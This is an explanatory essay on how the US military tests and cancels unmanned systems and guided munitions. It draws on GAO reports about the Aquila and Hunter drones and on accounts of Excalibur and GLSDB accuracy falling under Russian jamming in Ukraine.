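# How militaries evaluate and abandon autonomous systems after field trials

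## How militaries test unmanned systems and what an adapting enemy changes

An unmanned system is an aircraft or vehicle with no one aboard. An operator may steer it over a radio link, or it may steer itself using software. Armed forces use these systems to watch the enemy, direct artillery and attack, and usually test them before buying them in quantity. The record after testing is poor. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covers eight American drone programmes begun since 1979. The eight had cost more than $2 billion in total, but the government had ended three of them and only one had reached regular service.

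Some unmanned systems fail without enemy action because an engine stops or a radio lacks range. Others work until an enemy studies them and finds a way to defeat them. Testers can find a weak engine in a careful trial, but they have much more trouble testing for a countermeasure that the enemy has not yet invented.

### From requirement to full production

In the United States, a programme starts with a requirement, in which a military service states what the system must do, such as how far and how long it must fly and what it must carry. A badly coordinated requirement can end a programme early. For the Medium Range drone, the Navy and Air Force planned a jet that would fly 350 nautical miles into hostile airspace ahead of strike aircraft and send back video. The Navy was to build the aircraft and the Air Force the camera payload, but the prototype payload was too big for the space the Navy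 had left for it. Rodrigues recounted that the Air Force ended the payload contract in June 1993 and the Pentagon cancelled the drone that October, citing affordability.

Once a prototype exists, the programme office (the team that manages the purchase) runs developmental tests, often with the manufacturer, to compare the machine with its technical specifications. A separate agency within the service then runs the operational test, in which ordinary troops use the system. The U.S. Code defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) quotes the Pentagon's definitions of both terms. A system is effective if representative troops can accomplish the mission with it in the expected environment and against the expected threat. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, transport, safety and supply.

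The Army's Javelin anti-tank missile illustrates the difference between technical and operational tests. Its makers had changed the design in more than 50 places since the first operational test in 1993, and the Army argued that success in technical tests was enough assurance. The Pentagon's test office disagreed and had soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Even with no enemy interference, some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a faulty wiring harness on a restraining pin.

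Low-rate production is a limited first purchase, made before a service decides whether to move to full production and buy the quantity it planned for. It lets the factory start producing and gives testers units that resemble the later ones, so in practice it overlaps with operational testing. A small user test may come before the first batch and the main operational test after it. Each batch that a service buys before the main test makes the program more awkward to cancel.

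Some programmes skip the usual development phase. The Navy, impressed by Israeli successes with drones, did so when it bought nine Pioneer systems of eight aircraft each, starting in 1986. Interference from the ships' electronics and trouble recovering the aircraft on board soon caused crashes, and the Navy spent another $50 million to reach what it called a "minimum essential capability". Predator, a larger reconnaissance drone, went through a 30-month demonstration instead of traditional development. The demonstration included a combat trial, which means using a few aircraft in a real war to judge them. In 1995 Predators based in Albania flew over Bosnia. Enemy fire brought down one of them, and another crashed, reportedly because its engine failed. The drones returned to the region in 1996 after improvements.

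In the United States, the service that wants a system can give it up, the Secretary of Defense's office can cancel it, and Congress can withhold the money, but the testers cannot do any of these things. Britain, Germany, Russia and Ukraine each divide these powers differently.

### Why Congress created an independent test office

Before 1983, several organisations in the Secretary of Defense's office each handled part of operational testing, according to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998). The services ran the tests, and their overseers belonged to the acquisition community that wanted the weapons built. GAO later said the 1983 reform was made because this conflict of interest had led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field.

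*Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1983), presented to the Senate for GAO in June 1983, described how little of the enemy threat testers could reproduce. As of 1981, American simulators covered 61 percent of the potential threat from surface-to-air missile radars, 14 percent of that from ground-based jammers, and none of that from jammers on ships and aircraft, although airborne jammers had existed for years. A weapon could therefore pass every available test without facing the kind of jamming a Soviet force would have used against it.

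The Pentagon approved production of new electronics for the B-52 bomber in July 1979, eleven months before operational testing began. Testers had few of the necessary threat simulators, and some of those malfunctioned. The test manager told GAO that he could not satisfy himself that the system would counter the threat, but the Air Force deployed it anyway.

Even a clear result did not always change a decision. In 1982 the Navy's test force recommended against approving the F/A-18 aircraft for service in the attack role, partly because of its short range. That December the Navy recommended full production because it believed it had corrected the problems or soon would. Army testers found that electronic noise interfered with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, but the Pentagon left the finding out of the summary it sent to Congress. Conahan blamed "enormous pressures to proceed with production",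 including the perceived threat, long lead times and the influence of interest groups.

In September 1983, Congress passed a law creating a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* says Pentagon leaders and the defence industry objected vehemently. The director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons. Before a weapon enters full production, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable.

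The services complained that the office demanded more tests than they needed or could afford. In 1995 one of the law's authors warned the Senate that a conference committee was considering repealing the law (Congressional Record, 1995). GAO studied 13 weapons and sided with the office. For example, the office had insisted that mock battles for the Longbow version of the Apache helicopter include a demanding air defence with one specific threat. The trial showed that Longbows without the new radar ran a significant risk of being engaged on the way to their firing positions, which called the Army's planned mix of aircraft into question. A weaker team playing the enemy might not have exposed this risk.

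The director still has no veto. GAO stated clearly that the office could not keep an unproven weapon out of production, and the office's influence has always depended on whether the Secretary or Congress acts on its reports. Political pressure on the office had returned by the start of the second Trump administration.

### Remote control, autonomy and three targets for a jammer

Autonomy is the share of navigation, target finding or attack that a machine performs without an operator's command. Under remote control, that share is close to zero because a person watches the video and steers. A partly autonomous system does some tasks itself, such as flying a planned route or keeping a target in view after the operator has picked it. A fully autonomous weapon would search for, choose and strike targets with no further command. Since the share can differ from task to task, asking which tasks a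 drone performs alone is more useful than asking whether it is autonomous.

An enemy can attack some part of each arrangement with electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving radio links, satellite navigation or sensors. Jamming means broadcasting so much radio energy that a receiver can no longer pick out the signal it needs. A remotely operated drone usually has three receivers worth attacking.

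The control link carries commands from the operator to the drone. As the drone flies towards the enemy, it moves away from its operator and closer to the jammer, and radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 2 from the jammer, and both use equal transmitters and antennas, it receives 25 times as much power from the jammer as from the operator.

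The video link runs from the drone to the operator, so its receiver is on the ground. The receiver is often farther from the jammer than the drone is, and there may be a hill in between, so it is harder to jam. If the jammer does reach it, the drone may still obey commands, but the operator can no longer see where it is going.

The drone uses satellite navigation to find its position. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a jammer 20 kilometres away is a thousand times nearer, so at equal power its signal arrives about a million times stronger. An enemy can also transmit false satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes receivers that detect the direction of a jamming signal and block signals from that direction. A receiver needs at least four satellites in view and often has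 more, so it can still work with part of the sky blocked, but several jammers in different directions may leave it with too few.

More autonomy removes some of these weaknesses. A drone that needs no operator has no control link to lose. But it may still depend on satellites, and an enemy can hide from its sensors or deceive them.

### Excalibur in Ukraine

An adaptive opponent observes a system and changes equipment or tactics to defeat it. The best-known measurement of what such an opponent can do involves the American 155-millimetre Excalibur, a guided artillery shell. Gunners program the target before firing, and the shell steers itself there by GPS. A shell is not an unmanned system in the usual sense, but it is a simpler example because it has no control link or video feed, so an enemy can attack only its satellite navigation.

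Excalibur had been through the whole test procedure. Shephard Media's *US Army awards Raytheon $36m for Excalibur Ib* reports that Raytheon, its maker, had live-fired the current version, the Ib, more than 50 times before the last phase of development, which was to end with tests by soldiers. An earlier version had already been used in combat. Full production began in mid-2014, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon to continue Excalibur supply*.

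Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Excalibur hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 percent six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt, a former Pentagon research official, credited the figures to Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare at RUSI.

If each shell has the same chance *p* of hitting, the average number of shells per hit is 1/*p*, which is 1.4 at a 70 percent hit rate and 16.7 at 6 percent. A battery that wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit needs 2 shells at the higher rate and 38 at the lower. This calculation understates the number needed because it treats the shots as independent. A jammer beside the target interferes with every shell fired at that target, so firing more may achieve nothing.

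The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, which The Washington Post obtained and reported on in May 2024, put the hit rate above 50 percent in early 2023 and below 10 percent some months later. This means a hit took fewer than 2 shells at first and more than 10 later. The assessments relied on direct observation, but crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and many went unobserved. Neither Patt nor the Post specifies whether shells that failed on firing count as attempts. The timing is also uncertain. Patt wrote that the fall took six weeks but said "a few months" at the hearing, as Defense One (2024) reported, which fits the Ukrainian account better. A fall of at least fivefold within months looks well supported, but the claim of a fall from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks rests on secondhand figures from one expert.

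Satellite jamming may not explain all of the decline. The Ukrainian assessments identify jamming as the cause, but officials in Kyiv also told the Post that guided shells from other countries had become less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and no one could explain why.

Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped firing Excalibur before the United States stopped supplying it, around the end of 2023, partly because of jamming and partly because the shell required slow calculations and programming that an ordinary round does not. Other users did not abandon it. In November 2025 the US government approved a possible sale of 216 Excalibur shells to India for an estimated $47.1 million (Defense Security Cooperation Agency, *India*, 2025). That is about $218,000 a shell, though the package includes other equipment. At that price, a hit would cost some $310,000 at the early Ukrainian hit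 rate and $3.6 million at the later one. The US Army also requested funding for Excalibur in its 2026 budget, but it requires its next long-range shell to have a mode that works without GPS. The target for that shell's first service is fiscal 2030 (Sampson, *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*, 2026).

### The same bomb from the air and from the ground

Boeing and the Swedish firm Saab built the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) by attaching the GBU-39, a winged aircraft bomb, to the motor of the M26 artillery rocket. The American forces already had both in quantity. The GLSDB can reach 161 kilometres. Ukraine had poor results with it, and the United States held back further deliveries while engineers worked on changes.

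William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that one weapon had failed "for multiple reasons", including jamming and tactical and logistical problems. He did not name the weapon, but outside experts took it to be the GLSDB, whose failure press accounts usually attribute to Russian jamming. He added that soldiers in a desperate fight will try a new weapon three times and then throw it aside.

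The aircraft version's results support his caution. In the Ukrainian assessments, nearly 90 percent of the GBU-39s that pilots dropped in the same war struck their targets. The ground version's failure therefore involved how the rocket delivered the bomb as well as the bomb's guidance. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) supports this, reporting that the upgrade against jamming included stronger connections inside the weapon.

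Testers fired 19 of the upgraded bombs in early 2025, and deliveries were about to resume that March. Even if all 19 had hit, the 95 percent confidence interval would have included a failure rate as high as 15 percent. That estimate would also apply only to the jamming the range could produce. No results from the front appear to have been published since. The air-dropped bomb remains in use. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian pilot wipes out Russian assault-troop staging point*, reported a strike with it in November 2026.

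### What a trial result is worth

A trial result, such as a hit rate, holds only for the opponent present in the trial. If no one played the enemy, the result holds only for unopposed use. This limit applies to bad results too. The Post noted that American forces might not face the same difficulties as Ukraine's, because they have a stronger air force and more electronic countermeasures. Ukrainian units found that Western rockets sometimes did better after drones had attacked the known jammers near the target.

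Test results also become outdated, at a speed that is hard to predict. Patt put the peak of a new weapon in Ukraine at about two weeks, whereas Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year. A weapon's performance can also recover. The JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb, surprised Russian forces in February 2023 and lost accuracy within weeks. An improved version arrived in May, and Russia strengthened its jamming over the summer. The hit rate reached its low point in July but stayed above 60 percent for much of the year. By 2026, Russian guided bombs had become significantly more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

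A disappointing trial leaves the buyer with several options. It can cancel the weapon, as the Pentagon did with the Medium Range drone, or pause deliveries until engineers find a remedy, as with the GLSDB. It can repair the weapon in service, which kept both Pioneer and the JDAM in use. It can also use the weapon for less demanding tasks. One Ukrainian official described crews firing costly guided rockets at less important targets once jamming had spoiled their accuracy. Or it can field the system anyway and promise to fix it later, as the Air Force did with the B-52's electronics.

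## The US Army's Aquila drone, cancelled after its 1986–87 operational test

The US Army developed the Aquila, a small drone, to find tanks and other targets beyond the view of ground observers and to direct artillery at them. It weighed about 265 pounds, had a 13-foot wingspan and could fly for three hours. A catapult on a truck launched it, and a net caught it when it returned. It flew a pre-programmed course, which operators in a ground station could change over a jam-resistant radio link while they watched pictures from its television camera. It could only follow the route and steer into the net autonomously, so people had to search for the targets. Its laser could mark a target for the Copperhead, an artillery shell that homes in on reflected laser light.

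The Army ran the Aquila's operational test at Fort Hood, Texas, in the winter of 1986–87. GAO auditors watched launches and recoveries, collected results during the test, and attended most of the meetings where officials scored the failures. The drone performed badly even though nobody shot at it or changed tactics to defeat it.

### From $563 million to $2 billion

According to GAO's *Results Of Forthcoming Critical Tests Are Needed* (1984), the Army began in February 1974 with a simple idea, a pilotless aircraft with a small television camera that could look over the next hill. Early trials showed this was feasible. In August 1979 Lockheed, the only bidder, won the contract for full development, which the Army expected to take 43 months.

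By then the Army wanted the drone to do much more than carry a camera. In 1999, Rodrigues pointed out that several main parts, including the miniature jam-resistant link and a day-and-night sensor with a laser, did not exist when the Pentagon committed itself to the program. Trouble with the link alone added nine months to the schedule, and funding cuts and further faults stretched it to 95 months.

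In 1978 the Army expected to spend $563 million and buy 780 aircraft. By 1987 it expected to spend $2.025 billion and buy 376, according to GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987). The purchase portion of the budget, which also covered ground stations, rose from about $560,000 to $3.1 million per aircraft, partly because of inflation. Each aircraft alone cost $1.8 million, half of which was for the sensor.

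The Army also changed how it planned to use the drone. Under the original plan, launch crews would move with the forward artillery, so the aircraft had to be light enough for four soldiers to carry and had to land in a net instead of on a runway. Three hours in the air was enough because the crews would soon have to move again. In 1983 the Army moved launch and recovery to the rear, where these limits mattered much less, but it did not revise them. The drone now had farther to fly, which cut its time over targets from two and a half hours to between one and a half and two.

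GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1986) noted that other drones could fly for up to nine hours and carry 150 pounds, compared with the Aquila's 60. The Army had compared the Aquila with seven of them in 1984 and kept it, mainly because it expected the Aquila to be in service sooner. The comparison left out production and operating costs, the move to the rear and the payloads the Army wanted to add later. The Aquila might still have been favoured if these had been included, because some of its rivals needed runways, were easier to see and would have required more development.

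In April 1984 GAO advised the Pentagon to wait for more test results before asking Congress for production money. The Pentagon refused, arguing that its own review council would not start production before the drone was ready. Results over the next 20 months were erratic. In 1984, 10 of 66 flights ended in a crash or an unplanned parachute descent. The figure fell to 3 of 97 between January and May 1985, then rose to 8 of 92 between then and early December.

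In the summer of 1985, an Army review task force called the Red Team estimated that the Army would run out of aircraft before finishing an operational test. The Army suspended its tests that September, having just moved the programme to a different command under the seventh project manager in eight years. It gave Lockheed until the end of January 1986 to correct the major faults at the company's expense, which the Under Secretary of the Army regarded as the Aquila's last chance. After more developmental tests between February and October 1986, the Army decided the drone was ready for ordinary troops.

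### The test at Fort Hood

The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency ran the test, and the Pentagon's new test office approved the plan. In the first phase, from 17 November to 12 December 1986, the Aquila unit trained to work with an Army brigade and an artillery unit. In the second, which ended on 17 January, the agency rehearsed its data collection while the crews practised. The third phase, known as the record test, ran until 21 March, and the agency would base its evaluation on the 105 flights made in it. Three days of side tests and demonstrations followed.

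To complete a mission, a crew had to launch on time, fly the route, find a target and determine its position, direct artillery at it and recover the aircraft. Crews did all of this on 7 of the 105 flights, or 6.7 percent. Given the sample size, the underlying success rate was probably between 3 and 13 percent.

Launching caused much of the trouble. Crews had 60 minutes to launch after receiving an order, and the Army wanted them to meet that limit 80 percent of the time. They met it on 36 of 105 flights, or 34 percent. Most delays came from hardware and software faults. The built-in test equipment often showed no fault before or after a failed launch, so crews had to use repair guides that contained numerous errors.

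Once in the air, the Aquila completed 84 percent of its flights, including the landing in the net, exceeding the Army's criterion of 70 percent. Stars and Stripes' *Drone program reportedly delayed* (1987), citing a trade newsletter's unnamed sources, reported that the drones had finished the series without a crash. That was technically true, but on six flights the emergency parachute opened because of a technical fault. The parachute was meant to prevent a catastrophic crash, and the Army did not plan to fit one in combat.

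The crews' main job was to find targets, and they missed most of them. The testers set out groups of three or more armoured vehicles. Crews found 97 of 428 moving groups (22.7 percent) and 140 of 1,139 stationary ones (12.3 percent), or 15.1 percent overall. The Army's criterion for stationary groups was 30 percent.

Camouflage roughly halved the rate at which crews detected stationary vehicles. When GAO counted individual vehicles instead of groups, crews had detected 169 of 766 in the open (22.1 percent), 202 of 1,800 covered with vegetation (11.2 percent) and 70 of 709 under camouflage nets (9.9 percent). The difference between vegetation and nets is small enough to be chance. Armies hide their vehicles anyway, so an enemy could have used this defence without studying the Aquila.

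Test officials compared searching for targets to looking at a landscape through a soda straw. The television camera could not show targets clearly through cloud, smoke or camouflage, and the link that resisted jamming also made the picture worse.

The officials also blamed the crews' technique and thought better camera angles and more methodical search patterns would have raised the rate. The Pentagon went further, attributing most of the problems in the test to troops who did not yet know how to use the drone. It told GAO that the Aquila "promises great battlefield potential, once we learn how to use it". GAO accepted that training would help but thought the more serious problems, including launching and target detection, came mainly from the equipment. The camouflage figures support GAO on detection, because the same crews with the same training did twice as well when the vehicles were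 in the open.

When a crew did find a target, the laser worked well. Copperhead shells hit stationary targets in 10 of 12 attempts and moving ones in 3 of 5, a hit rate of 76 percent. The crews had fired 19 shells, but the scorers left out two that they judged unreliable. If those two are counted as misses, the rate is 68 percent. Neither figure includes failed launches or targets that the crew never found. Stars and Stripes reported that the Aquila could generally find and hit targets when the crew already knew where to look, but its success dropped significantly when the crew had only an area to search.

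### What the pass marks added up to

The Army had set a criterion for each step of a mission, based on what its officials thought reasonable. Nobody had calculated how often a drone that met every criterion would complete a whole mission. GAO did the calculation for a crew using conventional artillery, meaning unguided shells, against a stationary target group:

0.80 (launch) × 0.70 (flight and recovery) × 0.30 (detection) × 0.85 (artillery adjustment) = 0.14

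Each number is the chance of completing a step once the crew has completed the steps it depends on, so multiplying them gives the chance of completing every step. An Aquila that passed every part of the test would still have failed in about six attempts out of seven. For other combinations of target and ammunition, the chance of success ranged from 9 to 24 percent.

The 14 percent applies to one attempt on one group. GAO acknowledged that the chance to try again on other groups could raise the success rate somewhat. If the drone passes *n* groups and has an independent 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 chance of success with each, the probability of at least one success is 0.56 × (1 − 0.745^*n*), where 0.56 is the chance of launching on time and completing the flight. With three groups the result is 33 percent, and with any number of groups it cannot exceed 56 percent. In practice the chances are not independent,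 because the same fog or poorly aimed camera would make the drone miss one group after another.

GAO's larger objection was that the Army had not worked out what success rate would make the drone worth having in a war, so even a pass would not have shown that it was useful. The Army had done this kind of calculation for reliability, requiring 95 percent at launch, 82 percent in flight and 96 percent at recovery, which multiply to the 75 percent it required of the whole system.

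The Pentagon replied that a cost and effectiveness study, due in November 1987, would check the criteria. That was eight months after the test ended, and the Army's own guidelines called for such a study before the criteria were set. GAO also found that the criteria were in some respects easier than the Army's original requirement, which was to detect and identify a single vehicle. Crews in the test only had to detect, recognise and locate a group of at least three. Pentagon officials said the requirements document contained only technical thresholds, which were not meant as criteria for an operational test, but the document stated that it covered both technical and operational requirements.

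### How the scoring changed the results

Several results depended heavily on the counting rules. The test agency adjusted launch times to remove delays caused by a failure on an earlier mission, such as when a late first launch held up the second. This raised the number of on-time launches from 36 to 53, or 50 percent. The adjustment makes sense for judging how long a launch takes without earlier failures, but it excludes delays that a commander waiting for pictures would still have experienced.

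The agency's objection to the artillery results was stronger. After a first shell, the Aquila crew measured how far it had missed and sent a correction, and the guns then fired a volley of two to five shells. The volley succeeded if its average point of impact lay within 50 metres of the target and the crew had sent the correction within five minutes. Under this rule, 39 percent of volleys succeeded, while the Army's criterion was 85 percent. The agency objected that a single shell can disable a target even if the others land far away. Counting every volley that put at least one shell within 50 metres raised the figure to 78 percent. The original rule was certainly odd, since two shells that land 100 metres to the left and right of a target have an average point of impact exactly on it. But the new rule is easier to satisfy with a larger volley, and the Army had set the 85 percent criterion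 for the old one.

The table shows what happens if both sets of counts go through GAO's multiplication. It covers conventional artillery against stationary groups.

| Step | Criterion | Original count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch within 60 minutes | 80% | 34% | 50% |
| Complete the flight once launched | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| Find a stationary target group | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Adjust conventional artillery | 85% | 39% | 78% |
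| All four steps | 14% | 1.4% | 4.1% |

The adjustments triple the final figure, but it is still less than a third of what the criteria required. Changing the launch or artillery rules could not make up for the targets that crews never found. These figures are lower than the 7 in 105 for complete missions partly because the testers presented an average of about 15 groups per flight, so each crew had more than one chance.

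The reliability results depended even more on definitions. The record test produced 446 incidents, of which a scoring panel classed 89 as failures serious enough to prevent a mission. The panel blamed 64 of those on the equipment, 24 on soldiers and 1 on an accident. Technical reliability, which counted only the equipment failures, was 69 percent, close to the required 75 percent. Operational reliability, which also counted the soldiers' failures, was 49 percent. Army guidance called for operational figures, but the Army had not set an operational requirement for the Aquila to meet.

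Under either definition, the panel counted only failures that happened after a crew had received its order to launch, excluding faults that appeared while the crew was preparing the aircraft early. Test officials told GAO that they did not issue the order when they knew of a problem that would prevent a mission.

Lockheed's staff took part in the scoring meetings. GAO attended three of the five and concluded that the company's representatives had gone beyond technical advice and argued for scores that made the drone look more reliable. The panel scored two launch failures as maintenance actions after a representative said that the crew could have launched a backup aircraft. In one case the crew had tried the backup and found it unserviceable, which the representative did not mention. In another, the engine malfunctioned and the aircraft lost height. The representative said that it had completed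 its mission anyway, and the panel accepted this without checking, but test records showed that the aircraft had failed to perform one of its essential functions.

The panel also tended to blame soldiers when the cause was uncertain. Once, the emergency parachute opened while the aircraft was still on its launcher. Lockheed said this could happen only if the crew had not plugged in a cord properly, and the panel recorded an operator error. GAO found no evidence that the crew had made this mistake. Developmental tests had already identified problems seating the cord, and there were plans to redesign it. A separate analysis for the test agency listed 24 incidents that the panel had blamed on operators or their training, although other causes were possible. Seven of these incidents had prevented a mission.

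GAO questioned whether Lockheed's involvement was legal, because federal law restricted the role contractor employees could play in operational testing. The Pentagon denied that the involvement was abnormal. It said that the panel needed Lockheed to explain technical problems, and that the company could not have had undue influence because it had no vote. The two failures that became maintenance actions show the weakness of that defence, since Lockheed could influence the panel's decisions through the facts it gave the voting members.

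### What the test left out

The Aquila was meant to fly over an enemy's army and would have to survive its air defences. In a 1985 threat assessment, the Army concluded that air defences with good target acquisition would very probably detect, track and destroy it. At Fort Hood, the testers used stand-ins for two such weapons but obtained valid data on only one, which detected and tracked the aircraft and locked on to it with some consistency.

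None of this affected the Aquila's scores. A flight on which the simulated weapon locked on could still count as a success, and the agency did not plan to calculate how air defences or countermeasures would change mission performance. The stand-ins were at Fort Hood only for the first two weeks of the record test because they were needed for other tests. If air defences had shot down even one aircraft in five before it finished its mission, the 14 percent would have fallen to 11. Crews might also have flown the aircraft higher or kept it farther away to avoid fire, and would then have seen less.

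The Pentagon replied that the problem was not unique to the Aquila and could be reduced in various ways. Project officials mentioned changes to the design and to tactics, but the Army was still assessing them and would not have them ready by the planned start of production. It also had not studied how the new tactics would affect the search for targets.

The results on electronic warfare were more encouraging. The radio link appeared to withstand countermeasures, and earlier tests had shown that an enemy could not locate the ground equipment by its transmissions. The Army did not repeat those tests at Fort Hood.

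Other conditions favoured the drone. Fort Hood is rolling, sparsely wooded country, but the Army intended to use the Aquila in the hills and forests of central Europe. The laser cannot follow a vehicle that drives behind trees. The test agency considered the difference in terrain negligible, but GAO did not. Safety rules kept the drone on the ground when the cloud base was below 3,200 feet, and nobody asked the crews to launch at night. The ground station usually had four people in it, though it was designed for three. Lockheed's staff did the harder repairs, and the Army expected to depend on them until 1995, four years after the first units were due to receive the drone.

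The Aquila and other weapons faced easier conditions in testing than they would have in war. In July 1988, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* reviewed six systems, including the Aquila, and concluded that operational tests had tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to prove in combat. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) added that the Pentagon had often changed test plans after approving them, in ways that made the tests less realistic and favoured the system being tested.

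### The planned retest and the cancellation

The Army had planned to ask the Pentagon in August 1987 to approve full production. But Stars and Stripes reported that in 1986 Congress had barred the release of the first production money until the Army and the Pentagon certified that the Aquila had met all its test criteria. They could not certify this after the Fort Hood test, and the Army postponed its decision to 1988. Lockheed said it was generally very pleased with how the aircraft had performed.

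The Army scheduled more testing for the autumn, but only to show that crews could find more targets with better search techniques. They would search smaller areas for uncamouflaged targets. The Aquila would be attached to a manned aeroplane, so the trial could not test launching, reliability or survival. The Army's independent test agency would not run it. GAO warned that detection rates would probably rise under these conditions even if the drone had not improved. The new figures would therefore be hard to compare with the 15 percent from Fort Hood.

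GAO recommended that the Army postpone production until it had shown, in realistic tests, that it had solved the main problems. It also questioned whether the Aquila was worth buying with only a television camera, since an infrared sensor still in development might see at night and through smoke and camouflage. The Pentagon agreed that GAO's concerns were valid and promised to discuss them when it decided on production, though it called some of the criticism "unduly harsh". It still wanted to field the television version, which would be ready 12 to 18 months before the infrared sensor and would give the Army a capability it lacked. It added that television worked better than infrared in deserts, where a vehicle may be nearly as warm as the ground. GAO answered that fixing the Aquila's other faults might take that long anyway, and that the Army had designed the drone for Europe.

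The programme ended before the Pentagon made that decision. According to GAO, Congress removed its funding in 1988 and directed the Pentagon to combine the Aquila with other remotely piloted aircraft, and the fiscal 1989 defence budget included no money for it. Rodrigues said the Army terminated it in 1987, after eight years and $1 billion in development. The two accounts may describe different steps in the same process, since fiscal 1988 began in October 1987.

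It is also unclear how much the test contributed to the cancellation. Rodrigues attributed the cancellation to the Fort Hood results. Air & Space Forces Association's *On the Horizon* (1988) instead blamed growing requirements and cost overruns, and described a Congress exasperated with services that each insisted on developing their own drones. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) listed surveillance drones among the programmes the Pentagon had cut to meet a deficit-reduction agreement, along with the Copperhead shells that the Aquila was supposed to guide. The test probably mattered most because, under the condition Congress had set in 1986, a bad result automatically stopped the production money. The Aquila's supporters then had to defend a late and expensive drone in a year of cuts.

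Some interest in the design continued after the Army's decision. Lockheed offered a scaled-down version, the Altair, to foreign buyers, and some NATO countries were interested. The Pentagon used the remaining Aquilas to test ideas for other drones and put the services' unarmed drone programmes under a joint office. The main lesson of the Aquila was to test a drone under realistic conditions before producing it, but the Pentagon did not apply this for long. In January 1993 it began producing the Hunter drone before testing it that way.

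## The Hunter drone, bought before it was tested and used after it was cancelled

The Hunter was a propeller-driven reconnaissance drone with a 29-foot wingspan, more than twice that of the Aquila. Operators steered it from a ground station while it sent back video of targets up to 200 kilometres away. The radio link needed a clear line of sight, so when a Hunter flew farther out or behind hills, a second one had to fly closer to the station to relay commands and video.

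The Pentagon began the programme in 1989 as a joint purchase for the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, because Congress objected to each service developing its own drones. It hoped to save time by building the system from existing technology. It planned to buy 50 systems of eight aircraft each, at an estimated cost of more than $4 billion.

### Seven systems ordered after a small test

In September 1989 the Pentagon's joint drone office hired McDonnell Douglas and Israel Aircraft Industries to build two prototype systems each. American troops tested the prototypes on a small scale in June and July 1992. The office chose the Israeli design, and the American firm TRW took over the contract that December. In January 1993 the Pentagon approved low-rate production of seven systems, or 56 aircraft, for about $170 million.

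GAO had been advising the Pentagon since 1990 to run realistic operational tests before starting production. The Pentagon replied that it could show the drone was effective and suitable without testing it in every environment where troops might use it. *Allegations Involving the Procurement of the Hunter Unmanned Aerial Vehicle-Short Range System* (1996), a Department of Defense Inspector General audit prompted by a complaint to a fraud hotline, notes that the director of the Pentagon's independent test office recommended low-rate production in January 1993, despite GAO's advice.

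Hunter did poorly in the user test. According to Rodrigues, crews completed 4 of 11 relay flights. With so few flights, the true success rate could have been anywhere from 11 to 69 percent. Most of the Army and Marine units that were to receive Hunter needed the relay to reach their targets. The system needed an unplanned repair every 1.2 hours, while the requirement allowed one every 4 hours. Its built-in test equipment detected 11 of 154 faults and traced the cause of 2. The engines came from a motorcycle design and failed so often that testers thought a unit with two systems might have to replace between 3 and 10 a week. The Pentagon had agreed to pay up to $53,000 for each engine, although the whole motorcycle sold for under $8,000.

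In December 1993 Rodrigues reported that the Pentagon had left several important requirements untested or had tested them in unrealistic conditions. It had not evaluated whether Hunter could survive enemy fire or operate in a realistic hostile environment. All the faults found so far had appeared without an adaptive opponent, and nobody knew how Hunter would perform against one. Rodrigues concluded that the Pentagon had decided to produce the drone because of the schedule, not proven results. The Pentagon acknowledged that its testing had not covered every essential requirement.

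### Faults found after the order

In 1993 the project office checked whether soldiers could maintain Hunter with the contractor's training and manuals. The soldiers completed 56 of the 3,107 tasks in the manuals at the first attempt. After extensive revisions to the manuals, they completed another 1,526, bringing the total to about half. Testers considered the instructions for 1,347 tasks too vague to be worth revising. Without usable manuals, the services would have to pay the contractor to maintain Hunter. The contractor proposed a price equivalent to $6.8 million a year for one system, while the government had expected to spend $2.9 million doing the work itself.

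In March 1995, Rodrigues described how the aircraft pulled to the left and flew in a circle, even when programmed to fly straight and level, during acceptance tests of the first production system that began in May 1994. In June the agency responsible for accepting the system recommended stopping the tests, but the project office continued them. Because the aircraft could not reach the speed and altitude in the contract while flying straight, testers measured both while it circled. That October an aircraft went out of control and was almost totally destroyed, and the Pentagon grounded Hunter.

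The Pentagon still wanted to order four more systems to shorten a 23-month gap in deliveries and keep skilled workers at the factory. Rodrigues pointed out that the order would leave a gap of more than a year and keep fewer than 50 workers employed. He advised against buying more until Hunter had proved effective and suitable for all three services. The Navy's requirements were especially uncertain. The contractor had flown Hunter from a ship, but only after clearing all other aircraft off the deck, and at least five Hunters had crashed in accidents involving the tail hook they would use to land on a ship.

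The inspector general's auditors began work in August 1995 and upheld much of the complaint. The contracting officer had signed 34 waivers of contract specifications to accept five of the seven systems, and the production version had never had an operational test. Hunter had had 26 accidents since July 1991, which destroyed 12 aircraft. Faulty hardware and software had caused most of the crashes of production aircraft, and the Army reviewed the software and classed 12 problems as catastrophic.

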